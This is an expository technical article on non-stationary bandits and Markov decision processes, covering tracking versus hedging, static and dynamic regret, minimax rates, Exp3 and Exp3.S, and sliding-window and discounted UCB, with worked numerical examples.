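# Optimal behavior in non-stationary bandits and Markov decision processes

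## Changing environments and two ways of responding to them

Multi-armed bandits and Markov decision processes are the standard mathematical models of repeated choice under uncertainty. In a bandit, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and learns about their payoffs only by picking them. In a Markov decision process, the agent also has a state. Its choices affect which state it enters next, and what it can earn depends on that state. The textbook versions of both models keep the rules constant. In non-stationary versions, the payoffs or the probabilities of moving between states can change while the agent acts. A website choosing headlines, a shop setting prices and a glider pilot looking for rising air usually face such changes.

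When the environment changes over time, a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) might respond in one of two ways. It might follow current conditions, taking whatever action is best at the moment, or it might give up some reward now as a precaution against what comes later. Which response is right depends on details of the model that are easy to overlook, so we describe the models first.

### The bandit

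The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the basic protocol, in which an agent picks one of K arms in each of T rounds and observes only that arm's reward, a number between 0 and 1. Each arm a has a mean reward μ(a), which the agent does not know. In one of his examples, a news site shows each visitor one headline and earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The headlines are the arms, and their click rates are the mean rewards.

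Suppose headline A has drawn 6 clicks from 10 visitors and headline B has drawn 3 from 10. Showing A again is exploitation, because the agent is using what it already knows. Showing B is exploration, which probably loses a few clicks but may reveal that B's first ten visitors were unrepresentative. An agent that never explores can stay with the worse headline forever, but if it keeps splitting visitors evenly, half of them will see the worse headline.

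The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) handles this trade-off by optimism. For each arm the agent computes

UCB(a) = average reward from a so far + √(2 log T / n(a)),

where n(a) is the number of times it has played a, and it then plays the arm with the highest total. The square root is a margin of error, wide for arms with little data. Take T = 1,000, with A averaging 0.6 over 400 plays and B averaging 0.3 over 25. A's bound is about 0.79 and B's is about 1.04, so the agent plays B. If B's average stays at 0.3, its bound drops below A's at the 59th play and the agent returns to A.

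Thompson sampling, which dates back to a 1933 paper on drug testing, uses probabilities instead of margins. For each arm, the agent keeps a posterior distribution, which is its initial belief about the arm's mean updated by the rewards seen so far. It draws one value at random from each posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw. If the agent initially treats all click rates as equally likely, it plays headline B about one time in ten after the record above. With a hundred visitors per headline and the same proportions of clicks, it would almost never play B.

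Neither rule, in this basic form, accounts for the age of an observation, so a click from a thousand rounds ago counts as much as one from the last round. Some versions of UCB replace log T in the formula above with the logarithm of the current round, which makes the margin of a neglected arm grow slowly. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that because this logarithm is unbounded, the agent eventually tries every arm again. But the gaps between those visits lengthen as the run goes on, so if a poor arm turns good late, the agent may take a long time to find out.

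A posterior of this kind is a simple case of a belief state, the agent's probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe. More data tends to sharpen the belief state, but if the environment changes, the agent also becomes less certain between observations. Suppose a headline switches between hot and cold with probability 0.1 per round. An agent that has just learned that the headline is hot should assign probability 0.9 to its being hot in the next round, 0.82 in the round after and 0.76 in the one after that. This probability keeps falling toward 0.5 until the agent observes the headline again. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) takes a similar approach to the general case, where the agent starts with a joint distribution over the whole future sequence of rewards and updates it by the ordinary rules of conditional probability.

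### The Markov decision process

*Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling* (2019) describes a bandit as a decision problem with a single state. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of one or more states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward for each step it is delayed. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

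Take a fishing boat with two grounds. A day's fishing brings in 1 in the north and 0.6 in the south. Crossing from one to the other uses up a day with no catch, and one time in ten the weather forces the boat back. With γ = 0.9, a boat that stays in the north forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and a boat that stays in the south earns 6. If a boat in the south tries to cross until it succeeds, the value V of that plan satisfies

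V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × V),

which gives V ≈ 8.9. The boat should cross and accept the empty day. With γ = 0.5 the same sum gives about 0.95 for crossing and 1.2 for staying, so a more impatient boat stays put. In a bandit this calculation would never arise, because the agent could fish in the north the moment it decided to.

### What can change, and how

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a non-stationary Markov decision process by letting the transition probabilities and rewards depend on time, so that p becomes p_t and r becomes r_t. This definition does not specify the kind of change. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of decision models that adapt from their interaction history alone, classify changes by what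 changes, how the change unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe.

Change may be gradual, which is called drift, or occur at breakpoints, where payoffs or dynamics jump. One way to cover both is a variation budget, which caps the total change in mean rewards over the whole run. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, illustrate it with two arms and a budget of 3, where the changes can be spread over the entire horizon or all occur in the first third.

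Rewards and dynamics can change separately. Fish may become scarcer in the north, which changes the rewards and affects where the boat should be. Autumn storms may change the dynamics by making the crossing fail more often. According to *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers have fairly often let the dynamics change while holding rewards constant, or let both change together, but no known approach let every element of the problem vary.

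Models also differ in what the agent knows about how the environment changes. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, assume that the agent knows the random process driving the environment, but not the path it will take. Besbes and colleagues assume only the budget, with no random process. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner knows the current model exactly and a limit on how fast it can change, but not the direction of change.

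Environments also differ in whether they change only when the agent acts. In the model that Gittins and Jones introduced in 1974, only the arm that the agent plays can change state, so the agent has no reason to return to an arm just to check whether it has changed. In Whittle's restless bandit of 1988, arms change whether or not the agent plays them, so information about an unplayed arm can go out of date.

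Even large changes can be irrelevant to the choice of arm. A holiday might double the clicks on every headline without changing which headline to show. Min and Russo simulated two arms whose mean rewards were the sum of a fast-moving component common to both and a slower one specific to each. Both arms' mean rewards varied widely, but the better arm changed only five times in 1,000 rounds. When they varied the speeds of the components, the performance of several forms of Thompson sampling depended on the speed of the individual components and hardly at all on that of the common one.

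Whether a bandit counts as non-stationary can depend on how it is described. Suppose an arm's success probability is redrawn every round, uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The probability keeps changing, but because it averages 1/2, the arm can also be described as a fair coin that never changes. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) argues that the usual definition, a reward distribution that changes over time, can classify the same bandit as both stationary and non-stationary. The fair-coin description is the useful one for the agent here, since nothing it learns about this round's probability helps it in the next.

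Adding the time to the state also makes a changing process formally stationary. "North" becomes "north on day 40", and the transition probabilities and rewards then depend only on the state. An agent that knows in full how the environment will change can plan, for instance by working backward from the last day. The best policy generally depends on the date, whereas an ordinary discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that depends on the state alone.

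Adding the day to the state helps very little when the agent has to learn. Over one year the boat's two states become 730, and the boat visits each of them at most once, so the agent cannot estimate transition probabilities by returning to a state many times. Lecarpentier and Rachelson describe this as being unable to explore along the time axis. Including the day does help when the same year repeats, because the agent then sees day 40 again. Tracking time also helps with regular cycles, such as day and night, which the agent can treat as observable circumstances. Change that the agent meets only once and cannot predict remains hard.

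### Tracking and hedging

Tracking means estimating the current payoffs or dynamics and acting optimally for them. A news site tracks if it shows whichever headline has the highest click rate this hour. In an MDP, the corresponding agent is a snapshot planner, which treats the current dynamics as permanent and replans when they change. Each morning, a snapshot planner steering the boat would solve the equation above using that day's catches and chance of a successful crossing, as if those numbers would hold forever, and sail accordingly.

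Tracking can also help in environments that don't change. Sutton, Koop and Silver, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, contrast tracking with converging on one fixed solution. They give a small artificial stationary problem in which tracking can outperform any algorithm that converges, and they make the same point with a program that plays Go. A tracking algorithm's good performance is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that its environment is changing.

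Hedging means giving up reward under the current dynamics to do better if they change. It takes several forms, which protect against different things.

Re-testing is the continued sampling of choices that now look worse, in case they have improved. Shettleworth, Krebs and colleagues studied a simple case with pigeons in *Tracking a fluctuating environment*. One feeding site switched at random between a high and a low probability of reward, while the other offered a steady probability in between, and an optimality model predicted how often a forager should sample the fluctuating site. Suppose, for example, that the steady site yields 0.5 per visit and the other alternates between 0 and 1 in blocks of 100 visits. A forager that moves to the steady site during a bad block and never re-tests the other loses 50 in every good block that follows. A forager that checks the other site every tenth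 visit loses about 5 over a bad block, plus at most 4.5 from discovering the good block late.

A worst-case planner chooses the plan that does best under the most harmful change considered possible. Lecarpentier and Rachelson have in mind problems such as routing a glider through moving air. If a reward is 0.5 now and can shift by at most 0.02 per step, ten steps ahead it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the planner uses 0.3. It likewise assumes the worst case for the transitions, so it favors a route that still ends well if the rising air weakens as fast as it can.

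Keeping options open means staying where many later choices remain available. Suppose there is a third fishing ground far to the west that yields 1.1 a day, but headwinds make the trip home take two weeks. At today's catch rates, a sufficiently patient crew should move there. A crew that stays in the north catches 0.1 less a day, but if the fish move south, it can usually follow them and lose only one day's catch.

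This last precaution has no meaning in a plain bandit, because every arm is available at every round, whatever the agent played before. Total expected reward is the sum μ₁(a₁) + μ₂(a₂) + … + μ_T(a_T), and each choice enters exactly one term. If the agent knew the current means, taking the best arm at each round would therefore maximize the sum under any law of change that does not react to its choices, and pessimism about the future would not alter its decision. A choice affects later rounds only through what the agent learns from it, so the only useful form of hedging is re-testing arms, which is useful only because the agent does not know the current means. In an MDP, today's action also determines which state the agent is in when the change arrives, so hedging can help even an agent that knows the present perfectly.

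### Two benchmarks

To judge a policy, theorists usually compare its reward with that of some reference agent and call the shortfall regret. Static regret takes as its reference the best single arm in hindsight:

static regret = maxₐ Σₜ μₜ(a) − E[Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)].

Dynamic regret takes an agent that makes the best choice at every moment:

dynamic regret = Σₜ maxₐ μₜ(a) − E[Σₜ μₜ(aₜ)].

Here μₜ(a) is the mean reward of arm a in round t, aₜ is the arm the policy picks, and E is the expectation. The formulas differ only in whether the maximum is outside or inside the sum. If the means never change, the two quantities are equal.

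Static and dynamic regret differ when the best arm changes. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and they swap after every block of rounds. If the blocks are equally long and even in number, each arm gives a reward in half of the T rounds. The best fixed arm, which is the reference for static regret, therefore earns T/2, while a perfect tracker, the reference for dynamic regret, earns T. With T = 1,000 and blocks of 100, these rewards are 500 and 1,000. An agent that tosses a coin in every round also earns 500 on average, so its expected static regret is zero and its expected dynamic regret is 500. The perfect tracker has a static regret of minus 500. Besbes and colleagues note that the gap between the two references can grow in proportion to T, so small static regret may guarantee very little about performance in a changing environment.

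A real learner can do almost as well as the tracker here. If it switches arms whenever it receives a 0, it loses one round at each of the nine breakpoints and perhaps one more at the start, for a total of at least 990. This example is unusually easy because the learner can detect every swap from the arm it is already using. At the feeding sites above, a learner that stays at the steady site can't tell when the other has improved.

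The choice of benchmark therefore favors one kind of behavior. Under static regret, an agent can score perfectly while ignoring every change. Dynamic regret compares the agent with one that always knows which arm is best and so never has to re-test. Each re-test of a worse arm adds regret, and is worthwhile only if it leads to better choices later.

For MDPs, the choice of benchmark matters even more. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) divides the agent's time into episodes, lets an outside process change the MDP only between episodes, and sums the shortfall from the best policy for each episode. Every episode draws its starting state from the same distribution. A boat that starts every season from the same harbor is no worse off for having ended the last one far out west, so this measure gives no credit for ending a season near the other fishing grounds.

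## Dynamic regret: how much reward change must cost

If the best arm could change at random in every round, no agent could do better than guess, and its dynamic regret would grow in proportion to T. Useful theorems therefore have to assume a limit on how much the environment changes. The minimax regret is the smallest regret that a policy can guarantee not to exceed in any environment within that limit. For bandits, researchers have found it, up to constant and logarithmic factors, under two different limits.

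### Counting changes and adding them up

One limit applies to the number of breakpoints. Let S be the number of stretches over which all means stay constant, which is one more than the number of breakpoints. The other limit is the variation budget V of Besbes and colleagues, which requires that

Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V.

In each round, V counts only the largest change in any arm's mean reward. If two arms with mean rewards 0 and 1 swap places, the swap adds one to S and uses 1 unit of V. If a headline's click rate slides from 0.6 to 0.4 over 100,000 rounds, it uses only 0.2 units of V, but each of those rounds is a breakpoint, so S is too large to give a useful bound. Both measures also count changes that don't affect which arm is best, such as a holiday that doubles every click rate. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) gives bounds that count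 only changes severe enough to require new exploration.

For K arms and T rounds, the minimax regret is of order

√(KST) with S stretches, and

(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) with a budget of V.

The first rate follows from the stationary problem. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that, even if the means never change, for every agent there is a set of K arms on which its regret over T rounds is at least √(KT)/20, if T is at least K. A run with S equal stretches can contain S such problems, each T/S rounds long and unrelated to the one before. The total regret is then of order S × √(KT/S) = √(KST). With two arms and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 for one stretch, 4,500 for ten and 14,000 for a hundred.

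### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

For the second rate, Besbes and colleagues build an environment that is hard for every agent. They divide the run into blocks of Δ rounds. In each block, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others do so with probability 1/2. They draw the better arm independently at random at the start of each block, so nothing the agent learned earlier helps to find it. The last step is to choose ε and Δ to maximize the agent's regret.

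A larger ε makes each wrong choice more expensive but also easier to notice. An agent that divides a block evenly plays each arm Δ/K times, and the average of that many rewards has a random error of about √(K/Δ), ignoring constants. The most costly gap is about the same size:

ε = √(K/Δ).

At this size the agent cannot reliably identify the better arm before the block ends. It plays a wrong arm in some constant fraction of the rounds, so it loses on the order of εΔ = √(KΔ) per block. Over T/Δ blocks this adds up to

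(T/Δ) × √(KΔ) = T √(K/Δ).

Shorter blocks therefore cost the agent more, and only the budget stops them from getting shorter still. At each boundary the old favorite falls by ε and the new one rises by ε, which uses ε of the budget. If the T/Δ boundaries use up the whole budget, then

(T/Δ) × √(K/Δ) = V, and so Δ = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3).

Putting this Δ into T √(K/Δ) gives (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For two arms and a million rounds, again ignoring constants, the numbers are as follows.

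| | V = 1 | V = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Block length Δ | 12,600 | 585 |
| Number of blocks | 79 | 1,710 |
| Gap ε | 0.013 | 0.058 |
| Regret | 12,600 | 58,500 |

These figures give only the rough scale of the loss. With two arms, an agent that tosses a coin picks the better arm half the time, so in the first environment it loses only about 6,300. But it is hard to do much better. An agent that spent a whole block of 12,600 rounds comparing the two arms evenly would still misidentify the better arm about 8% of the time, and it would have no rounds left in the block to use what it had learned.

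The same budget causes much less regret when used in a single change. If two arms with mean rewards 0 and 1 swap places once, V is also 1, but there are only two stretches, and the first formula gives a regret of about 2,000. Many small changes are worse because each is so hard to detect. This is also why the best achievable regret grows as √T for a fixed number of breakpoints but as T^(2/3) for a fixed budget. As the run gets longer, the worst environment divides the same budget among more and smaller breakpoints. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the agent's average reward never approaches that of a perfect tracker.

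### Algorithms that match the bounds

The algorithms that reach these rates build on Exp3, which Auer and colleagues designed for rewards that may follow any pattern at all. Each arm a has a weight w(a), initially 1. In each round the agent plays arm a with probability

p(a) = (1 − γ) × w(a)/W + γ/K,

where W is the sum of the weights and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the chosen arm pays x, the agent multiplies that arm's weight by exp(γx / (K p(a))). The division by p(a) compensates for how rarely the agent tries an unpopular arm. If it plays an arm one time in fifty, it credits each reward fifty times over, so the arm's expected credit per round equals what the arm actually pays.

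Auer and colleagues proved that a suitably tuned Exp3 has a static regret of at most 2.63 √(KT ln K), no matter how the rewards change. Static regret compares the agent only with the best fixed arm, so this bound guarantees little about tracking over a long run. But over a short run, a good fixed arm does nearly as well as a perfect tracker. Besbes and colleagues therefore restart Exp3 every Δ rounds, erasing all its weights.

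The best restart interval Δ balances two sources of regret. If the means move by a total of v within a block, the arm that was best at the start of the block is never more than 2v behind the current best. Summed over all blocks, relying on that one arm adds at most 2ΔV to the regret. Learning from scratch in every block adds about T √(K/Δ), as before. The first term grows with Δ while the second shrinks, and they are of the same order when Δ is about K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3). The lower bound uses the same block length, so the restarted algorithm's regret matches that bound, apart from a factor logarithmic in K.

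The tuning shows how much extra exploration a changing environment requires. With two arms, a million rounds and no change, Exp3 would pick an arm uniformly at random in about 900 rounds. For V = 1, the recipe of Besbes and colleagues restarts about every 11,150 rounds and makes about 8,500 random picks. For V = 100, it restarts every 518 rounds and makes about 39,500. The agent makes these picks even if the rewards never change, so assuming a large V leads to a lot of unnecessary exploration in a calm environment.

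Auer and colleagues also proposed Exp3.S, a version without restarts. It keeps the minimum probability γ/K on every arm. After each round, it also adds a small share of the total weight W, equal to eαW/K, to every arm's weight, where e is about 2.72 and α is typically 1/T. The minimum probability makes the agent keep re-testing arms that look worse. The added share keeps their weights large enough that a few good results can change the agent's behavior.

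For example, suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B gives 0 for the first 500,000 rounds of a million, and then they swap. The tuning that Besbes and colleagues give for V = 1 sets γ to about 0.034, so the agent plays an arm at the minimum probability about once in 59 rounds. Each reward of 1 from an arm at that probability multiplies its weight by e. Plain Exp3 with the same γ would also keep testing B and soon see its new reward. But A's weight would by then be about e^8,500 times B's, so B would need some 8,500 rewards to catch up, which would take the rest of the run. Exp3.S never lets B's weight fall below about 1/740,000 of the total, so B needs only 14 rewards to catch up, and the agent returns to the better arm after roughly 800 rounds.

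In the regret bound for Exp3.S, each recovery adds about K ln(KT)/γ, and re-testing adds about γT over the whole run. For S stretches, the bound is smallest when γ is near √(KS ln(KT)/T), which gives a regret of order √(KST ln(KT)). This tuning requires a bound on S in advance. According to Suk and Kpotufe, the first algorithm to guarantee the optimal rate without knowing the number of changes appeared only in 2018. Some methods of forgetting do not reach that rate. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) prove that a UCB rule with a sliding window must incur regret on the order of T^(2/3) even with at most one breakpoint, whatever the window length.

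In simulations by Besbes and colleagues, the rewards of two arms rose and fell in opposite phase with V = 3. Over horizons of up to 300 million rounds, the regret of Exp3.S grew at close to the predicted rate of T^(2/3). The algorithm adjusted to each crossing with little delay, but it earned slightly less than a policy that always played the better arm, because it kept trying the worse one. An earlier test with a growing budget, V = 3√T, fits the theory less well. The regret of restarted Exp3 grew roughly as T^0.92, where the formula gives T^0.83, although the runs lasted only 3,000 to 40,000 rounds, which makes them a weak test of a long-run rate.

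### The cost that remains without noise

In the block construction, the agent incurs regret because noise in the rewards makes the better arm hard to identify. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) separates this regret from the regret due to monitoring arms that may improve while the agent is not playing them. Even when rewards are noiseless, so that one play reveals an arm's current mean, the minimax regret is of order √(KVT) for V of at least 1, as long as √(KVT) does not exceed T.

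A simple policy shows where this comes from. The agent checks every arm once every H rounds and otherwise plays whichever arm did best in the latest check. The checks add at most KT/H regret in total, and acting on old results adds at most about HV. Both bounds equal √(KVT) when H = √(KT/V). For two arms and a million rounds, √(KVT) is about 1,400 for V = 1 and 14,000 for V = 100. Noise thus accounts for most of the 12,600 and 58,500 above, but better measurements would not remove the need to re-test, because an abandoned arm can improve without affecting the rewards of the arm in use.

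Zhang also calculates how little reward this re-testing can lose. In a simple example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and a second gives 0.25, but at some unknown time the second may jump permanently to 0.75. The agent knows all this except whether and when the jump happens. If it tests the second arm in one round out of 1,000, it loses about 250 in total reward over a million rounds without a jump. After a jump, it takes 1,000 rounds on average to notice, and loses another 250. If it tests only once in 100,000 rounds, it loses just 2.5 without a jump, but about 25,000 if the jump comes early.

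Zhang proves that no policy can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. A policy that loses almost nothing when the environment stays constant can therefore lose a lot if the environment changes. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) contains an earlier, similar argument. It takes an arm that a policy rarely plays, improves that arm during one period only, and uses how rarely the policy had played it to derive a lower bound on the loss.

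### Arms that never stop moving

The bounds so far allow for the worst pattern of change within a limit. *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, by Slivkins and Upfal, instead studies arms that drift at random. Each arm's mean reward follows a Brownian motion, moving every round by an independent random step with standard deviation σ, the arm's volatility. The mean bounces back when it reaches 0 or 1. In the long run every arm averages 1/2, so the best fixed arm is a poor benchmark. With two arms, always playing the one with the higher current mean earns about 0.67 per round.

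Here the agent's knowledge goes out of date as fast as the agent can renew it, so regret does not shrink with experience. Slivkins and Upfal therefore measure the average loss per round over an unlimited run. The effect of volatility on this loss depends on what the agent observes. If playing an arm reveals its exact current mean, the lowest possible loss per round is of order Kσ², up to logarithmic factors, provided K is well below 1/√σ. If the agent sees only noisy rewards, their best algorithm loses about Kσ per round. Their only lower bound for that case is still Kσ², and they left the gap open. *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information* (2009) later reached the same upper bound with a more general algorithm.

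The lower bound has a short proof. The two best arms are within a fraction of σ of each other with probability about Kσ. When they are, either may be ahead by about that much in the next round, and the agent cannot know which, so it loses on the order of σ. Multiplying this loss by the probability gives an expected loss per round on the order of Kσ².

For two arms and σ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would lose 0.0002 per round if it saw the means and 0.02 if it saw only rewards. Over a million rounds, the total losses would be 200 and 20,000. Doubling σ quadruples the first loss and doubles the second. Restarted Exp3 has a weaker guarantee of about (Kσ)^(2/3), which is 0.07 per round here.

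To reach the rate of Kσ², the agent has to choose when to re-test each arm. After t rounds without a play, an arm has typically drifted by about σ√t. The algorithm of Slivkins and Upfal re-tests an arm only when this drift could have closed its gap to the leader. With σ = 0.01, an arm that was 0.05 behind is re-tested after about 25 rounds, and one that was 0.3 behind after about 900. A simpler policy that checks all arms at fixed intervals has a regret rate on the order of Kσ, even though it also observes the exact means.

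A variation budget gives too high an estimate of regret for such arms. Two arms with σ = 0.01 use about 0.011 of budget per round, for which the worst-case formula gives a regret of about 0.28 per round, more than the 0.17 an agent would lose by choosing at random. The budget counts every step, including the many that undo earlier ones, whereas the environment in the lower bound uses all of its budget to increase regret.

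### What the benchmark rewards

*NCCL-BOT* (2026) uses bandits to tune a library for communication between GPUs. In one test, the best and worst settings swap measured performance during a run, and the paper calls static regret meaningless there because the best arm changes. That goes a little far, since restarted Exp3's dynamic regret guarantee is derived from a static regret guarantee on short blocks. A user may also want both guarantees in case the environment changes little. Algorithms that adapt to an unknown amount of change may have worse static regret, and *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) seeks both guarantees when rewards have no noise.

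Dynamic regret compares the agent with a perfect tracker, which has no need to hedge. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2018) describes the learner's task as estimating the present while hedging against future changes. Since every arm of a bandit stays available, the learner can hedge only by keeping its information up to date. Exp3.S re-tests arms, and restarted Exp3 starts over, at a rate chosen for the worst pattern of change. Neither favors an arm because its future looks safer.

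## Forgetting old observations: discounting and sliding windows

Plain UCB gives old and new observations equal weight, so an arm with a long record can keep a high estimate well after its rewards have dropped. A simple remedy is to reduce the influence of old observations. Garivier and Moulines analyzed two ways of doing so in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, the 2008 paper mentioned above. Sliding-window UCB uses only the last W rounds, while discounted UCB uses the whole record but gives each observation less weight as it ages.

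### How the two rules work

Both rules still add a margin of error, or bonus, to an average and play the arm with the highest total, its index. In sliding-window UCB,

index(a) = average reward from a in the last W rounds + √(2 log W / N(a)),

where N(a) is the number of times the agent played a in those rounds. If N(a) is zero, the index counts as infinite and the agent plays the arm at once. No arm can therefore go unplayed for much longer than W rounds.

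Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor γ, slightly below 1, after each round. An observation that is i rounds old has weight γ^i. (In an MDP the discount factor shrinks future rewards, whereas here it shrinks past ones.) The algorithm computes

N(a) = sum of the weights of all plays of a,

average(a) = sum of (weight × reward) over those plays / N(a),

index(a) = average(a) + √(2 log n / N(a)),

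where n is the sum of N over all arms. In a long run n approaches 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.999 corresponds to a memory of about 1,000 rounds. The constant inside the square root varies between versions.

While an arm goes unplayed, both sums in its average shrink by the same factor, so the average doesn't change. But N(a) keeps falling, so the bonus grows. With γ = 0.999, the bonus doubles about every 1,390 rounds and eventually lifts the arm's index above the leader's. In the windowed version, N(a) falls by one whenever an old play leaves the window.

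Suppose the averages for headlines A and B stay at 0.6 and 0.3. With γ = 0.999, B's index overtakes A's whenever B's weighted count falls below about 77 out of 1,000, so the agent shows B in about one round in 13. Each of those rounds loses an average of 0.3 clicks, or about 23,000 clicks over a million rounds. Plain UCB would show B only about 300 times and lose about 90 clicks. The discounting agent has this extra loss even when nothing changes, and its regret grows in proportion to T unless its memory gets longer as the run does.

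### How long the memory should be

A longer memory averages out more noise but lets in more outdated rewards. Suppose the agent divides its plays evenly among K arms, and each arm's mean drifts by at most v per round. A window of W rounds then contains W/K observations per arm, and their average has a random error of about √(K/W). The oldest of them may be out of date by vW. The total error is therefore roughly

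√(K/W) + vW,

which is smallest when W = K^(1/3) / (2v)^(2/3). At that point noise accounts for two thirds of the error and drift for one third, and the total is 1.5 × (2Kv)^(1/3). For two arms:

| Drift per round | Best window | Error with that window | Error with the other row's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 79 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.0001 | 368 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The error grows with the cube root of the drift, so it falls only by about half when the environment changes ten times more slowly. If the agent loses about this much in each of T rounds, its total loss is of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), with V = vT, which is the rate for a variation budget derived above. This calculation is rough, because UCB does not play its arms evenly and an error of 0.24 does no harm if the best arm is ahead by 0.5. But it shows that forgetting cannot make an agent accurate in an environment that drifts quickly,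 because a memory short enough to be current contains too few observations.

### Belief inertia

Observations from before a change can make an algorithm slow to revise its ranking of the arms, an effect Mendelson and Tadmor call "belief inertia". For several standard algorithms, they construct noiseless environments with a single breakpoint in which regret grows in proportion to T.

Explore-then-commit is the simplest of these algorithms. It plays each of the K arms m times, picks the one with the highest average and plays that arm for the rest of the run. For the proof, let arm K pay 1 and all the others 0 during the first mK rounds. The agent loses 1 on each of its (K − 1)m plays of the other arms, and then correctly commits to arm K. At that moment arm 1 starts to pay 1 and every other arm pays 0. The agent now loses 1 in each of the remaining T − mK rounds, so its regret is

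(K − 1)m + (T − mK) = T − m.

Since m is at most T/K, this is at least (1 − 1/K)T. With two arms, ten plays of each and 1,000 rounds, the agent loses 990.

This loss comes from the commitment itself, and hardly at all from old data. The agent's averages were accurate, and its choice was right when it made it. After committing, the agent receives only zeros and never uses them, so even erasing its record would make no difference. A larger m would help only by postponing the commitment.

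Old evidence outweighs new evidence in ε-greedy, which plays a random arm with probability ε and otherwise the arm with the highest average reward. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm 2 gives 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second. Arm 2's average reaches 0.5 only when the agent has collected as many ones from it as zeros. With two arms, 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, the agent has about 26 zeros by halftime, and collecting 26 ones takes about as long as the second half. Raising ε does not solve this, because the agent then also collects more zeros in the first half. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every ε there is an environment of this kind in which ε-greedy has a regret of at least T/8 over T rounds.

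UCB can also fail after a change, even though it deliberately returns to uncertain arms. Suppose that two arms both pay 0 for the first 30,000 rounds of a million. UCB alternates between them, so each has 15,000 zeros and an index of about 0.0429, all of it bonus. Arm 1 then starts to pay 1 and arm 2 starts to pay 0.043. The indexes are tied, so half the time the agent plays arm 2 next. If it does, the total rise in arm 2's average from then on is always larger than the total fall in its bonus, so its index stays above arm 1's, which remains at 0.0429. The agent therefore plays arm 2 for the remaining 970,000 rounds, earning 0.043 per round when it could earn 1. The same construction defeats the version of UCB in which a neglected arm's bonus grows with the logarithm of the round, because the bonus grows too slowly.

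A sliding window limits the damage, since the old zeros eventually drop out. Why, then, does sliding-window UCB still have regret of order T^(2/3) for every choice of window, as reported above? The proof by Mendelson and Tadmor combines two environments:

- Nothing changes, and one arm is better than the rest by about √(K log W / W). With so small a lead, the agent returns to the best arm only if at least 3/20 of its window has gone to the others. Otherwise some neglected arm has the higher index. The agent keeps making these plays for the whole run, and loses on the order of T √(K log W / W).
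- There is one breakpoint, of the kind that defeats plain UCB. The agent stays with the wrong arm until the old zeros start to leave the window, and loses an amount proportional to W.

Increasing the window length W reduces the loss in the unchanging environment but increases the loss at the breakpoint. The two losses are of the same order when W is about (K log T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and the regret is then of this order too.

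Exp3.S has regret of order √(KT log(KT)) whenever there is at most one breakpoint, so the extra loss comes from the window, not from the difficulty of the environment. But this loss matters mainly in very long runs. For two arms and a million rounds, the proof guarantees a loss of only about 1,500, while √(KT log(KT)) is about 5,400.

The result is consistent with the rate of about √(T log T) that Garivier and Moulines obtained for a fixed number of breakpoints, because they hold the gap between the best arm and the others constant as T grows. That is reasonable when the gap is known to be, say, 0.3. With their window length of about 2√(T log T), a gap that shrinks as T grows can raise the regret to order T^(3/4). A site that doesn't know how close its headlines are should expect the T^(3/4) rate.

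### Letting another bandit choose the window

The best window depends on how fast the environment changes, which the agent rarely knows in advance. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, use a second bandit algorithm to choose the window, a method they call bandit-over-bandit. They work mainly with linear bandits, where each arm has d known features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights that drift over time. An ordinary two-armed bandit is a special case with d = 2.

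The method divides the run into blocks. Exp3 treats each window in a short list as an arm and picks one at the start of each block. Sliding-window UCB then starts from scratch and uses that window until the block ends. The block's total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the chosen window's payoff, which Exp3 uses to update its weights. Exp3 is suitable because a window's performance may change unpredictably from block to block, and Exp3's static regret guarantee holds for any pattern of payoffs.

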